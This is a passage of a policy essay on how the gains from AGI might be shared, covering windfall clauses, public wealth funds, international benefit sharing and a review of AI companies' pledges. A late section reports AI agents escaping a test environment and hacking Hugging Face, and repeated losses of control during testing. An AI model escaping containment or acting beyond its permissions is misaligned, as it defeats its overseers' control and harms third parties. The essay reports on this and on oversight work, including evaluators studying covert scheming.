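The result also holds only if the companies care about the causes. With the same lead and enmity, no pledge makes the winner better off if w is above two thirds. Every competitor has to sign, so Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once all of them have signed. The model assumes a single winner, a disaster that hurts everyone equally, and a prize the winner can divide. A company that wanted power more than money would still race.

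The most doubtful assumption is that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to leave the clause once they learned who was ahead, so they call it credible. But that finding compares racing with the clause to racing without it. Once the winner has built its AI safely, it keeps 0.8 if it pays and 1 if it refuses. If both companies thought there was only a 50% chance that the winner would have to pay, safety would be 0.6 instead of 0.8. A project that already had a legal monopoly would have nobody to race, so the clause could only share its gains.

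### Ways to avoid paying

A company could try to avoid a windfall clause by recording its profits in a subsidiary that hadn't signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by counting the whole corporate group's profits, wherever it earned them. They add that selling the AI to an outsider would not help much, because the price would count as profit, but this is true only if the price reflects what the AI will earn. A company with no other profits could sell an unfinished AI for $100 billion and stay below the 0.1% threshold. Neither it nor the buyer would then owe anything, even if the buyer went on to earn trillions from the AI.

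The project could also reduce its payment by spending the money before it counts as profit. Suppose it has 2% of world product left after ordinary costs and spends three quarters of that on further research. Its reported profit falls to 0.5% of world product, and its payment falls from 0.209% to 0.004%. The research would also make the project more powerful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for later work, since they want companies to be able to reinvest sensibly. They suggest basing the payment on the company's stock-market value instead, because managers can't push that down without angering shareholders, though the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

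Courts may struggle to enforce a windfall clause even against an ordinary company. *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem*, which John Bridge wrote as a law student, examines English law. An English court usually values a loss at the date of the breach and ignores possibilities it considers "remote speculation". A developer that abandoned the clause two years before its AI took off might convince a sceptical judge that the windfall had been too unlikely to count. The court could order the developer to honour the clause instead, but it seldom does this when money would be adequate compensation. It also won't make the developer break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so an early sale could be impossible to undo. A general duty to perform the clause in good faith might have covered such tactics, but in a companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge doubts that English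 courts would enforce one. A developer may therefore expect to lose less by breaking its promise than by keeping it.

Bridge recommends that an agreed panel of experts set the damages. He also recommends that the distributor give the developer something in return, because an English court won't order anyone to carry out a one-sided promise. The contract could also state that both parties consider a windfall a real possibility, but he thinks a court would probably strike this out as a penalty. He shelved the project in 2023 without settling whether other countries' laws have the same gaps. O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to be more helpful, since they have traditionally enforced pledges to charity. The problem should also be smaller once a company has reported the profits, because anyone can then calculate what it owes.

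But by then, the company may be too powerful to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They propose choosing courts with wide jurisdiction, making the company pay the distributor's lawyers, and giving the distributor any AI that would help the company in court. None of this would help against a project that could ignore the ruling, and under this scale the projects that owed the most would be the hardest to sue.

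A government project might have no profit to share, because it could supply its AI free to ministries and the army. Its gains would then be cheaper services, better weapons and influence abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a nation sign a windfall clause but say it would need a measure other than profit. The government could make the project a state company that published accounts, as Saudi Aramco does, but it would still control the company's prices and spending, and therefore its profit. A clause for a government project would be harder to evade if it committed the government to sharing something outsiders could count, such as a tenth of the project's computing time.

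### Taking a share before the project succeeds

A company that issued shares to the distributor in advance would have one fewer promise to break after it succeeded, because the distributor would already own part of it. Bridge thinks a promise of shares is also easier to enforce than a promise of cash, because English courts treat some shares as unique and may order a company to deliver them. A distributor could sell a few shares early, while courts and markets still worked, and keep the money whatever happened later.

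Giving away shares now would cost developers more, since they would bear the cost even if no windfall ever came. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a compromise in which the distributor holds bonds that turn into shares only if the company makes windfall profits. They would also let the company sell new investors preferred shares, which are paid first, so that signing didn't make it harder to raise money. Insiders could misuse this by issuing preferred shares to themselves, leaving the distributor with very little. The distributor's shares would carry no votes, so it could not block this from within the company.

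Taxes don't depend on a developer's consent, and an elected legislature has a better claim than a private fund to decide how to spend the money. But a tax passed after the project succeeds has to survive the project's lobbying. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI would have to be for the US government to finance payments worth 11% of national output, about the cost of a basic income, from the income AI earns for its owners. If the government captured about 15% of that income, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it can do. Capturing 33% would lower this to 3.2 times. By the same formula, capturing all of it would lower the requirement to about 1.5 times, or somewhat less far if public ownership raised costs. The model leaves out any new jobs AI might create, and Nayebi presents it as a stress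 test, not a forecast. The results suggest that a government could get much of the money without owning the whole project.

A public wealth fund holds shares or other assets for the public and uses the returns for public spending or dividends, as Norway's fund does with oil money. By late 2026 several governments were considering such a fund for AI, but few had bought any assets. In the United States, President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed Public Wealth Fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), while Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a fund that pays dividends to Americans.

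OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 per American, at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking. When Trump was later asked about buying into OpenAI and Anthropic, he said only "I might". His model is the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which didn't give the government a board seat.

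Canada has gone further by announcing that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in stages in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. At Cohere's valuation of more than $20 billion, that would buy a stake of no more than about 6%. The government also plans to put C$25 billion into a Canada Strong Fund, which could buy shares in Canadian AI companies. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* reported that the fund had not yet hired any executives or board members. Malaysia's prime minister has ordered a study of an AI wealth fund but has not said who would pay for it or who would benefit, according to Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*.

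No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause of the kind proposed in 2020, though OpenAI once had a related mechanism, a cap on investors' returns. A non-profit called the Windfall Trust now studies ways to share the gains from AI, but it doesn't appear to have a claim on any leading developer's profits.

Supporters of public stakes see benefits beyond money. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends", such as a board seat that could give officials early warning of what a company was building. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that developers may want the government as a shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

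The suspicion about regulation would matter more for a successful AGI project than for today's companies. A government with 5% of one company among many loses little by fining it. If the dividends from a single project paid for pensions and hospitals, legislators would have a strong reason to keep renewing the project's powers. They could reduce this danger by investing the dividends in a broad fund and spending only the returns, so that public services could survive the project's closure. A national fund would still leave people in other countries with nothing, unless its owners chose to include them.

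## Sharing access, ownership and security with other countries

The project or its host government could share seven things with other countries, and recipients can rely on some of these more than others.

| What a country receives | Can the project take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capabilities? | Does it give power over the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Only payments it hasn't yet made | Hardly, unless the country buys chips | No |
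| Shares | Yes, if the host seizes them or taxes away the profits | No | Only if they carry votes |
| Use of the models | Yes, at any moment | Somewhat, though the project can refuse requests | No |
| Computing power | Yes if the country rents it, no once it has its own chips | Yes, if it can train its own AI | No, but the country needs the project less |
| Model weights and training methods | No | Yes, more than anything else | No, but the country needs the project much less |
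| A vote | Only by changing or ignoring the rules | No | Yes, while the project obeys the rules |
| A promise not to attack | Yes | No | No |

The safest ways to share powerful AI tend to be the least reliable for the recipient. A project can let foreigners use its AI through an API (application programming interface), a connection that keeps the weights on the project's own computers. The project can then cut off anyone who tries to build a weapon, but it can just as easily cut off a government that votes against it at the United Nations. Once a country has its own copy of the weights, the project can no longer cut off its access for either reason.

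### What countries want and what they could use

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides what could be shared into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. It also identifies three motives for sharing: helping poorer countries grow faster, enabling them to build and regulate AI themselves, and gaining customers, allies or support for safety rules for the leading states. These motives can conflict. A country that wants independence gains little from an API, while a state that shares access to win allies may prefer them to stay dependent.

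Access is also worth less in places that lack the means to use it. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $240 a year everywhere, more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Computing power is also of little use without engineers and electricity. Money is more flexible, since a government can spend it on clinics or power lines if those matter more than AI.

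Markets might spread many of the benefits anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that AI prices have fallen quickly and that people in most countries can download capable models, but that this may depend on competition between developers, which a single project would have ended. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI for people whom commercial developers serve badly. If only one project sold the best AI, the collaborative would have to accept the project's terms or build a worse system of its own.

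### Whether everyone has a claim to the gains

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI. A theoretical opportunity isn't enough, because people must actually be in a position to enjoy the goods or services. They give five arguments:

- People have a right to essentials such as health and education. When states fail to provide them, the duty can pass to whoever is best able to help.
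- Someone who can do enormous good at little cost to himself ought to do it.
- It is unfair that birthplace decides so much. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country.
- Developers build on knowledge that humanity accumulated over centuries, and on the present work of miners, teachers and many others.
- The rules of the world economy are unjust, and those who profit from them share a duty to put this right.

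The first argument supports sharing only until people's basic needs are met. The second seems weak if AI costs a trillion dollars to build, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that this is still small compared with the possible gains. The fourth may not cover a remote fishing village that contributed nothing obvious, but they reply that nobody could work out who contributed what, so the practical answer is to include everyone.

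Together, the arguments make a good case against the winner keeping all the gains, but they don't establish how much it owes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, and leave open whether the benefits should come as cash, free services or cheap products. They also treat the claim to benefit as separate from any right to a say in governing the technology, so a project could meet their standard and still rule everyone it supported.

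### Forethought's offer to non-members

The draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" offers benefits to countries that stay outside the project but remain in good standing. To do so, a country must not try to train a model above 10^27 computing operations without permission, or attack a member, including by cyberattack. In return, it can buy restricted access to the project's AI through an API and trade in products that AI has developed. It also receives a share of the profits, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft doesn't define. The draft promises the ability to buy frontier chips only to members.

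The profits come from the 10% of equity that the treaty reserves for countries in good standing. Half of this equity is split equally between the countries and half by population. If 193 countries qualify, each gets 0.026% of the project's equity from the equal half (5% divided by 193). A country with 1% of the world's people gets another 0.05%, for a total of about 0.076%.

This is what three countries would receive in a year when the project paid out profits worth 1% of world output, or $1.17 trillion at the 2025 level.

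| Population | Share of the project | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (roughly Tuvalu) | 0.026% | $303 million | $30,000 |
| 82 million (1% of the world) | 0.076% | $888 million | $11 |
| 1.46 billion (roughly India) | 0.92% | $10.7 billion | $7 |

The half divided equally among countries would make tiny countries rich and do little for the others. Forethought reserves seats on the project's board for countries that provide more than 1% of the investment, and even India's share would be too small to qualify. If members invested $1 trillion, a seat would cost over $10 billion.

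The project's members would also decide which countries are in good standing. This is a major decision, so the United States would have a veto. It could keep a country out if qualifying required a vote, or protect a friendly country that had cheated if expulsion required one.

### Would it prevent theft, sabotage or a rival project?

Forethought wants non-members to gain enough that they don't steal the weights, race or threaten war. The profits alone probably wouldn't achieve this, because on the same assumptions China would receive about $10 billion a year, roughly 0.05% of its economy.

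Access to trade is a much stronger inducement, because countries that lose good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade, which could be most trade if AI goes into most products. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which states that want certification must restrict trade in AI products with states that lack it. Dennis and colleagues warn that such offers can be coercive. A powerful state could block technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then present lifting its own restrictions as a benefit.

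Whether the package works depends on how likely cheats are to be caught and how much countries trust the offer. In an invented example, a government values having its own AGI at 100, the package at 15 and exclusion at 0. An attempt to steal the weights has a 10% chance of success. After a failed attempt, the government keeps the package if nobody notices and is excluded if caught. If a failed theft has a 50% chance of being detected, trying is worth 16.75 (10 from possible success and 6.75 from possibly keeping the package), so the government tries. If the chance of detection is 90%, trying is worth only 11.35, so the government is better off accepting the package.

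The offer should therefore work better against a rival project, which needs large and visible data centres, than against theft, which may leave no trace. But detection isn't enough if the government doubts the project's promises. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the project would honour the package, the package would be worth 7.5 to it, less than the 10 it could expect from theft even if every failure were detected.

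A government that sabotaged the project would also lose its dividend, but a government that fears conquest won't care much about a dividend. The promise on sovereignty addresses that fear directly. But once the project is far stronger than everyone else, it could break this promise with fewer consequences than any other part of the package. The promise is also vague. An invasion would clearly violate it, but the draft doesn't specify whether using AI to persuade a country's voters or bankrupt its industries would too.

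Sharing defensive technology could support the promise. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence, and note that the United States already gives China satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in space. A country that had used the project's AI to repair its software would keep the repairs if it lost access. But an AI that can find flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in other people's, so the project might share the repairs but not the AI itself.

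Giving rivals more of the technology could encourage them to race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing narrows the gap between leader and follower, which makes a country more likely to enter a race it would otherwise have considered hopeless. Cash and restricted access have less of this effect, which is a good reason for Forethought to prefer them.

### Buying a share before success

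*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that outsiders own part of the project from the start. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Even the host country's strategic rivals would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. In the version with a single company, the host government could help it by hindering competitors or letting it buy them.

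Shareholders would not necessarily have much control. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of shares that earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might be restricted to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI. If a company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the first class would earn 90% of the profits but carry less than 8% of the votes, while the third would carry 85%. Bostrom would like votes to be widely held too, but the model does not guarantee this.

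Foreign governments would have other kinds of influence. They could refuse to let the company do business on their territory, put diplomatic pressure on the host country or, as a last resort, seize data centres within their borders. If the company's charter committed it to a public benefit, they might also sue the company in the host country's courts.

Buying shares requires money, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom compares his model with a project owned by the US government. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini index of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. A national project would score 0.96 even if all Americans benefited equally, because the other 95.8% of humanity would get nothing. His model is slightly less unequal by this measure, but people outside the US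 who can't afford shares would get no dividend from either.

Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them. At OpenAI's hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, the 0.076% stake that Forethought would give a country of 82 million people would cost about $1.1 billion. A poor government might reasonably spend that on hospitals instead. If it waited until success looked certain, the price could be far higher, but if it bought early, it might back the wrong company. Buying shares in every serious contender would reduce that risk but cost more.

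### What would stop a government from taking the shares

Investors abroad would have to trust the host government not to seize the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom thinks familiar property law may be more robust than a new institution designed for AGI. He also expects rich and influential shareholders, in the host country and elsewhere, to defend the law that protects their investments. Multinational companies in unstable countries sometimes bring in prominent local families as partners for the same reason.

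The weakness is that the host government could treat foreign shareholders worse than its own citizens. It could buy out foreigners at a low price and leave citizens' shares alone, or even give citizens the foreigners' shares. It could also leave everyone's shares alone and raise taxes. Raising the tax on profits from 21% to 80% would leave shareholders with $20 of every $100 of profit instead of $79, cutting their income by about three quarters. Bostrom wants the host to promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. But he also expects an AGI company to be a tempting target, because it would employ few people and voters might blame it for mass unemployment.

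He adds physical protections much like those in Forethought's plan, with data centres in several countries and shutdown devices under foreign control. The American data centres might need regular signed messages from foreign governments to keep running. If nine governments held keys and the data centres needed at least four messages, any six governments could stop them by withholding their messages, but five could not. As with other shutdown devices, the host country might remove this one.

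Share ownership protects outsiders best while courts still matter and the company still needs investors. Bostrom intends it mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes people will be better able to design a permanent system by then. He doesn't expect it to end rivalry. China might invest heavily and still build its own AI, because the United States could restrict exports of the best systems however many shares China owned. He thinks ownership might at most reduce the urgency or scale of rival projects for now.

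### Fairness and payment for restraint

Benefit sharing can be a matter of fairness or a reward for good behaviour, and the choice between them changes who receives the benefits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions both views. The first is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share the benefits. The second treats sharing as a deal, like the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries receive something in return for access to their genetic resources.

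If the purpose of sharing is fairness, most of the money should go to the poorest people. If the purpose is to discourage states from stealing the weights or building a rival AI, most should go to the states that could do so, many of which are fairly rich. Forethought's formula, which divides half the money by country and half by population, targets neither group. A combined scheme could pay people according to need and offer capable states something they want more than money, such as the right to inspect the project.

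Making benefits conditional creates another conflict. A payment for restraint deters cheating only if it stops when a government cheats. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that everyone has a claim to benefit, which must include people who had no say in their government's attempt to steal the weights. The project could reduce the conflict by keeping medical and educational services available to everyone, while withdrawing dividends and commercial access from governments that broke the rules.

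### Payment without a vote

Neither purpose gives outsiders any political power. A country that receives money or access without a vote depends on the winner's goodwill. Dennis and colleagues describe how, once such a country relied on the AI for its economy and public services, the project's host could threaten to cut it off unless it changed its policies. Goodwill has a poor record in foreign aid. The UN has long set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income, but only five of 31 donors exceeded it in 2023. Even a close ally can lose a promised share of a technology it helped to create, as Britain did after 1945.

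Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that rivalry between the United States and China already affects who benefits from AI. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest sharing governance as well as benefits, so that poorer countries help make the rules. They cite a UN comparison in which 118 countries had joined none of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC proposal would share both benefits and influence, but the benefits would go only to participating states.

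Depending on the winner may still be better than being excluded. Most countries can't build AGI, so refusing the offer wouldn't make them independent. It would leave them with no dividend and no AI, and the project could still attack them. Even an unreliable promise might be worth accepting. Bostrom also considers a future in which AI makes its owners so rich that one slightly generous person could provide for everyone on Earth. He doubts that this prospect would reassure governments beforehand, partly because many people care about their position relative to others as well as having enough.

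The reply fails if a country that accepts would end up worse off than if it had refused once the benefits stop. With the earlier value of 15 for the package and a 40% chance that the project keeps its word, the offer is worth 6 on average. If a broken promise would also leave the country worse off by 10, because its hospitals had come to rely on the AI, the average value falls to zero. It is negative for a country that also has to give up a promising AI industry of its own. India or France might therefore reasonably refuse terms that Malawi should accept.

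A country that accepts can still limit its dependence. It could save its dividends in a fund outside the host's control, train its own engineers, and keep older models that can run its hospitals if its access ends. These steps wouldn't give it a say in what the project does, but they would make it harder for the project to blackmail the country.

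## What AI companies have pledged, and which pledges lasted

Several leading AI companies have promised to share the gains from AGI or to limit their own control over it. None has built AGI, so nobody knows whether they would keep these promises after succeeding. But the oldest promises date from 2014, and some have already become expensive to keep.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as an attempt to build AGI for the public. *An Open Letter*, by Not for Private Gain, reproduces an email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk. Altman thought they could arrange it so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". They and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, and it published a Charter of principles in April 2018.

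The first principle commits OpenAI to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all". The principle doesn't specify how much anyone should receive, or when. OpenAI would judge for itself what benefits everyone, and might decide that selling a useful product worldwide is enough.

Under the same principle, OpenAI pledges to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". This wording allows some concentration of power, and OpenAI would have to decide whether its own monopoly was undue. The Charter does not require OpenAI to hand over an AGI.

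OpenAI also accepts a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first, but members of the public usually can't sue a charity for neglecting theirs. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

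Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that it had betrayed its non-profit origins. According to Fortune (2026), a jury found in May 2026 that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so the judge dismissed his claim of breach of charitable trust. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

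OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to building AGI, as well as which of them was ahead. If it gave a rival a 60% chance of success within two years and itself a 70% chance, the rival would pass the typical test, but OpenAI could keep competing because it expected to finish first. Another principle in the Charter, that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective, gives it a reason to keep competing. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise for any rival.

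If OpenAI kept this promise, it might help create a single AGI project. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so OpenAI could require the other project to agree to a later handover in return for its help, but it doesn't have to.

The text has hardly changed, if at all. Willison (2026) found the same wording in copies going back to March 2019, as described in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and the promise to stop and assist was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But OpenAI now has a second set of principles, which Altman (2026) lists in *Our principles* as democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This expectation is much weaker than a promise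 to stop competing. OpenAI (2026) named these five principles as its guide in its June 2026 public policy agenda.

Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He doesn't mention the older promise in his post, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by it.

### From a cap on profits to a share of them

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and its non-profit parent would receive everything above the cap. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, and its return was capped at 100 times that amount, or $100 billion, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The arrangement resembled a windfall clause, except that the non-profit would have received all of the profit above the threshold, rather than at most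 half.

In late 2024, investors provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring* puts the foundation's stake at 26%. Microsoft received roughly 27%, which OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion, so the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion.

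Whether the foundation lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors get paid first and their caps total $500 billion, an invented figure.

| Total profit paid out | Non-profit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

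The foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI transforms the economy. It has a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of the difference. Sales of new shares to investors reduce the foundation's percentage ownership.

Even so, one argument for the exchange is that, as with a windfall clause, shares the foundation can sell early are safer than a claim on future profits. Another is that OpenAI might have failed to raise enough money with the cap in place. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described the restructuring as part of nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission".

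### What the attorneys general saved

OpenAI had originally wanted the non-profit to stop overseeing the business. It dropped this idea in 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Both then attached conditions to the restructuring. The main ones are in a memorandum signed with the California Department of Justice (2025):

- The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them.
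- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

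These powers would continue after success as long as the AI still answered to the company's directors, but they have weak points. The foundation's control depends on a special class of shares that its own board can give up. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the agreement, counts only two people on the foundation's 11-member board who don't also sit on the company's. One of the two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such member.

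The Charter is less protected than the foundation's control. California requires the company to publish the Charter, and Delaware expects the company to use the Charter's principles in pursuing the mission. But California's list of changes that require advance notice does not include changes to the Charter.

Not for Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, accepts that the promise to stop and assist survived along with the rest of the Charter. But it argues that the public lost the non-profit's governance of any AGI that OpenAI develops. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, saw the safety committee's powers and the directors' duty to consider only the mission as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

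California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is suing both the OpenAI foundation and the company, and wants up to $2,500 from each for every violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But a court could count many more violations, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct.

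OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If California wins, companies will have more reason to make their public statements about safety true, but they could also reduce their legal risk by promising less.

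### The clause that would have cut off Microsoft

Microsoft's contract once contained a term that depended directly on success. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. The contract then went through several versions:

- At first, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025).
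- Under an agreement from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reported this in December 2024.
- From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would end when the panel confirmed AGI, and its rights to research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.
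- In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost exclusivity.

The last version appears to have ended the clause. In its early form, it was a sunset clause with a serious flaw, because OpenAI decided whether AGI had been reached and would benefit if it had. The 2023 definition corrected this in the investors' favour by letting Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its investors in full. Even at its strongest, the clause would only have kept AGI from Microsoft, leaving OpenAI with AGI and one fewer partner able to restrain the company.

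### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave some control to people with no financial stake in the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, can elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees chose their first director in 2024. As with OpenAI's foundation, their power doesn't end when the company builds AGI. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Investors could weaken the trust after AGI has made control of the company most valuable.

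Also in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed this promise in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. An earlier version had already let Anthropic lower its standards if a rival built an equally dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

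The new condition makes a pause unlikely while several companies are close together. A single AGI project would have a large lead, so it could not use close competition as an excuse. But the project would still own the AI after a pause, and Anthropic has not promised to hand over the AI.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that, before the sale, the founders had signed an agreement that would put any AGI they built under an ethics board instead of Google's ordinary management. This is probably the closest any leading developer has come to an advance handover agreement. Google has not published it, so outsiders can't check who would sit on the board or whether the agreement still applies.

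DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it relied on Google for money and computers. In 2019, Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

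### The pledges of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

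OpenAI began to act on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

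Some researchers think this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to the accord. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but suspects that OpenAI is replacing Altman's stronger pledge with the weaker accord.

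Neither the evaluator pledge nor the accord includes a promise to give up or share power after success. Evaluators could still make a handover easier if they stayed long enough to learn where the company keeps its models and who can change them.

### What became of each pledge

| Pledge | Trigger | Who could enforce it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: use AGI for the benefit of all and avoid undue concentration of power | Influence over AGI | Its boards and the attorneys general | Still published, but untested |
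| OpenAI: stop competing and assist | A careful rival close to AGI | Its boards and the attorneys general | Still published, but missing from the 2026 principles |
| OpenAI: profits above the cap go to the non-profit | Returns above the cap | Non-profit board and the attorneys general | Ended in 2025 |
| OpenAI: non-profit control | None, since it applies all the time | The attorneys general | Kept after they intervened |
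| OpenAI and Microsoft: AGI clause | AGI, as judged by OpenAI and later by a panel | Either company | Apparently ended in April 2026 |
| Anthropic: trust elects directors | Stages based on time and funding | Trustees, unless enough shareholders override them | In place |
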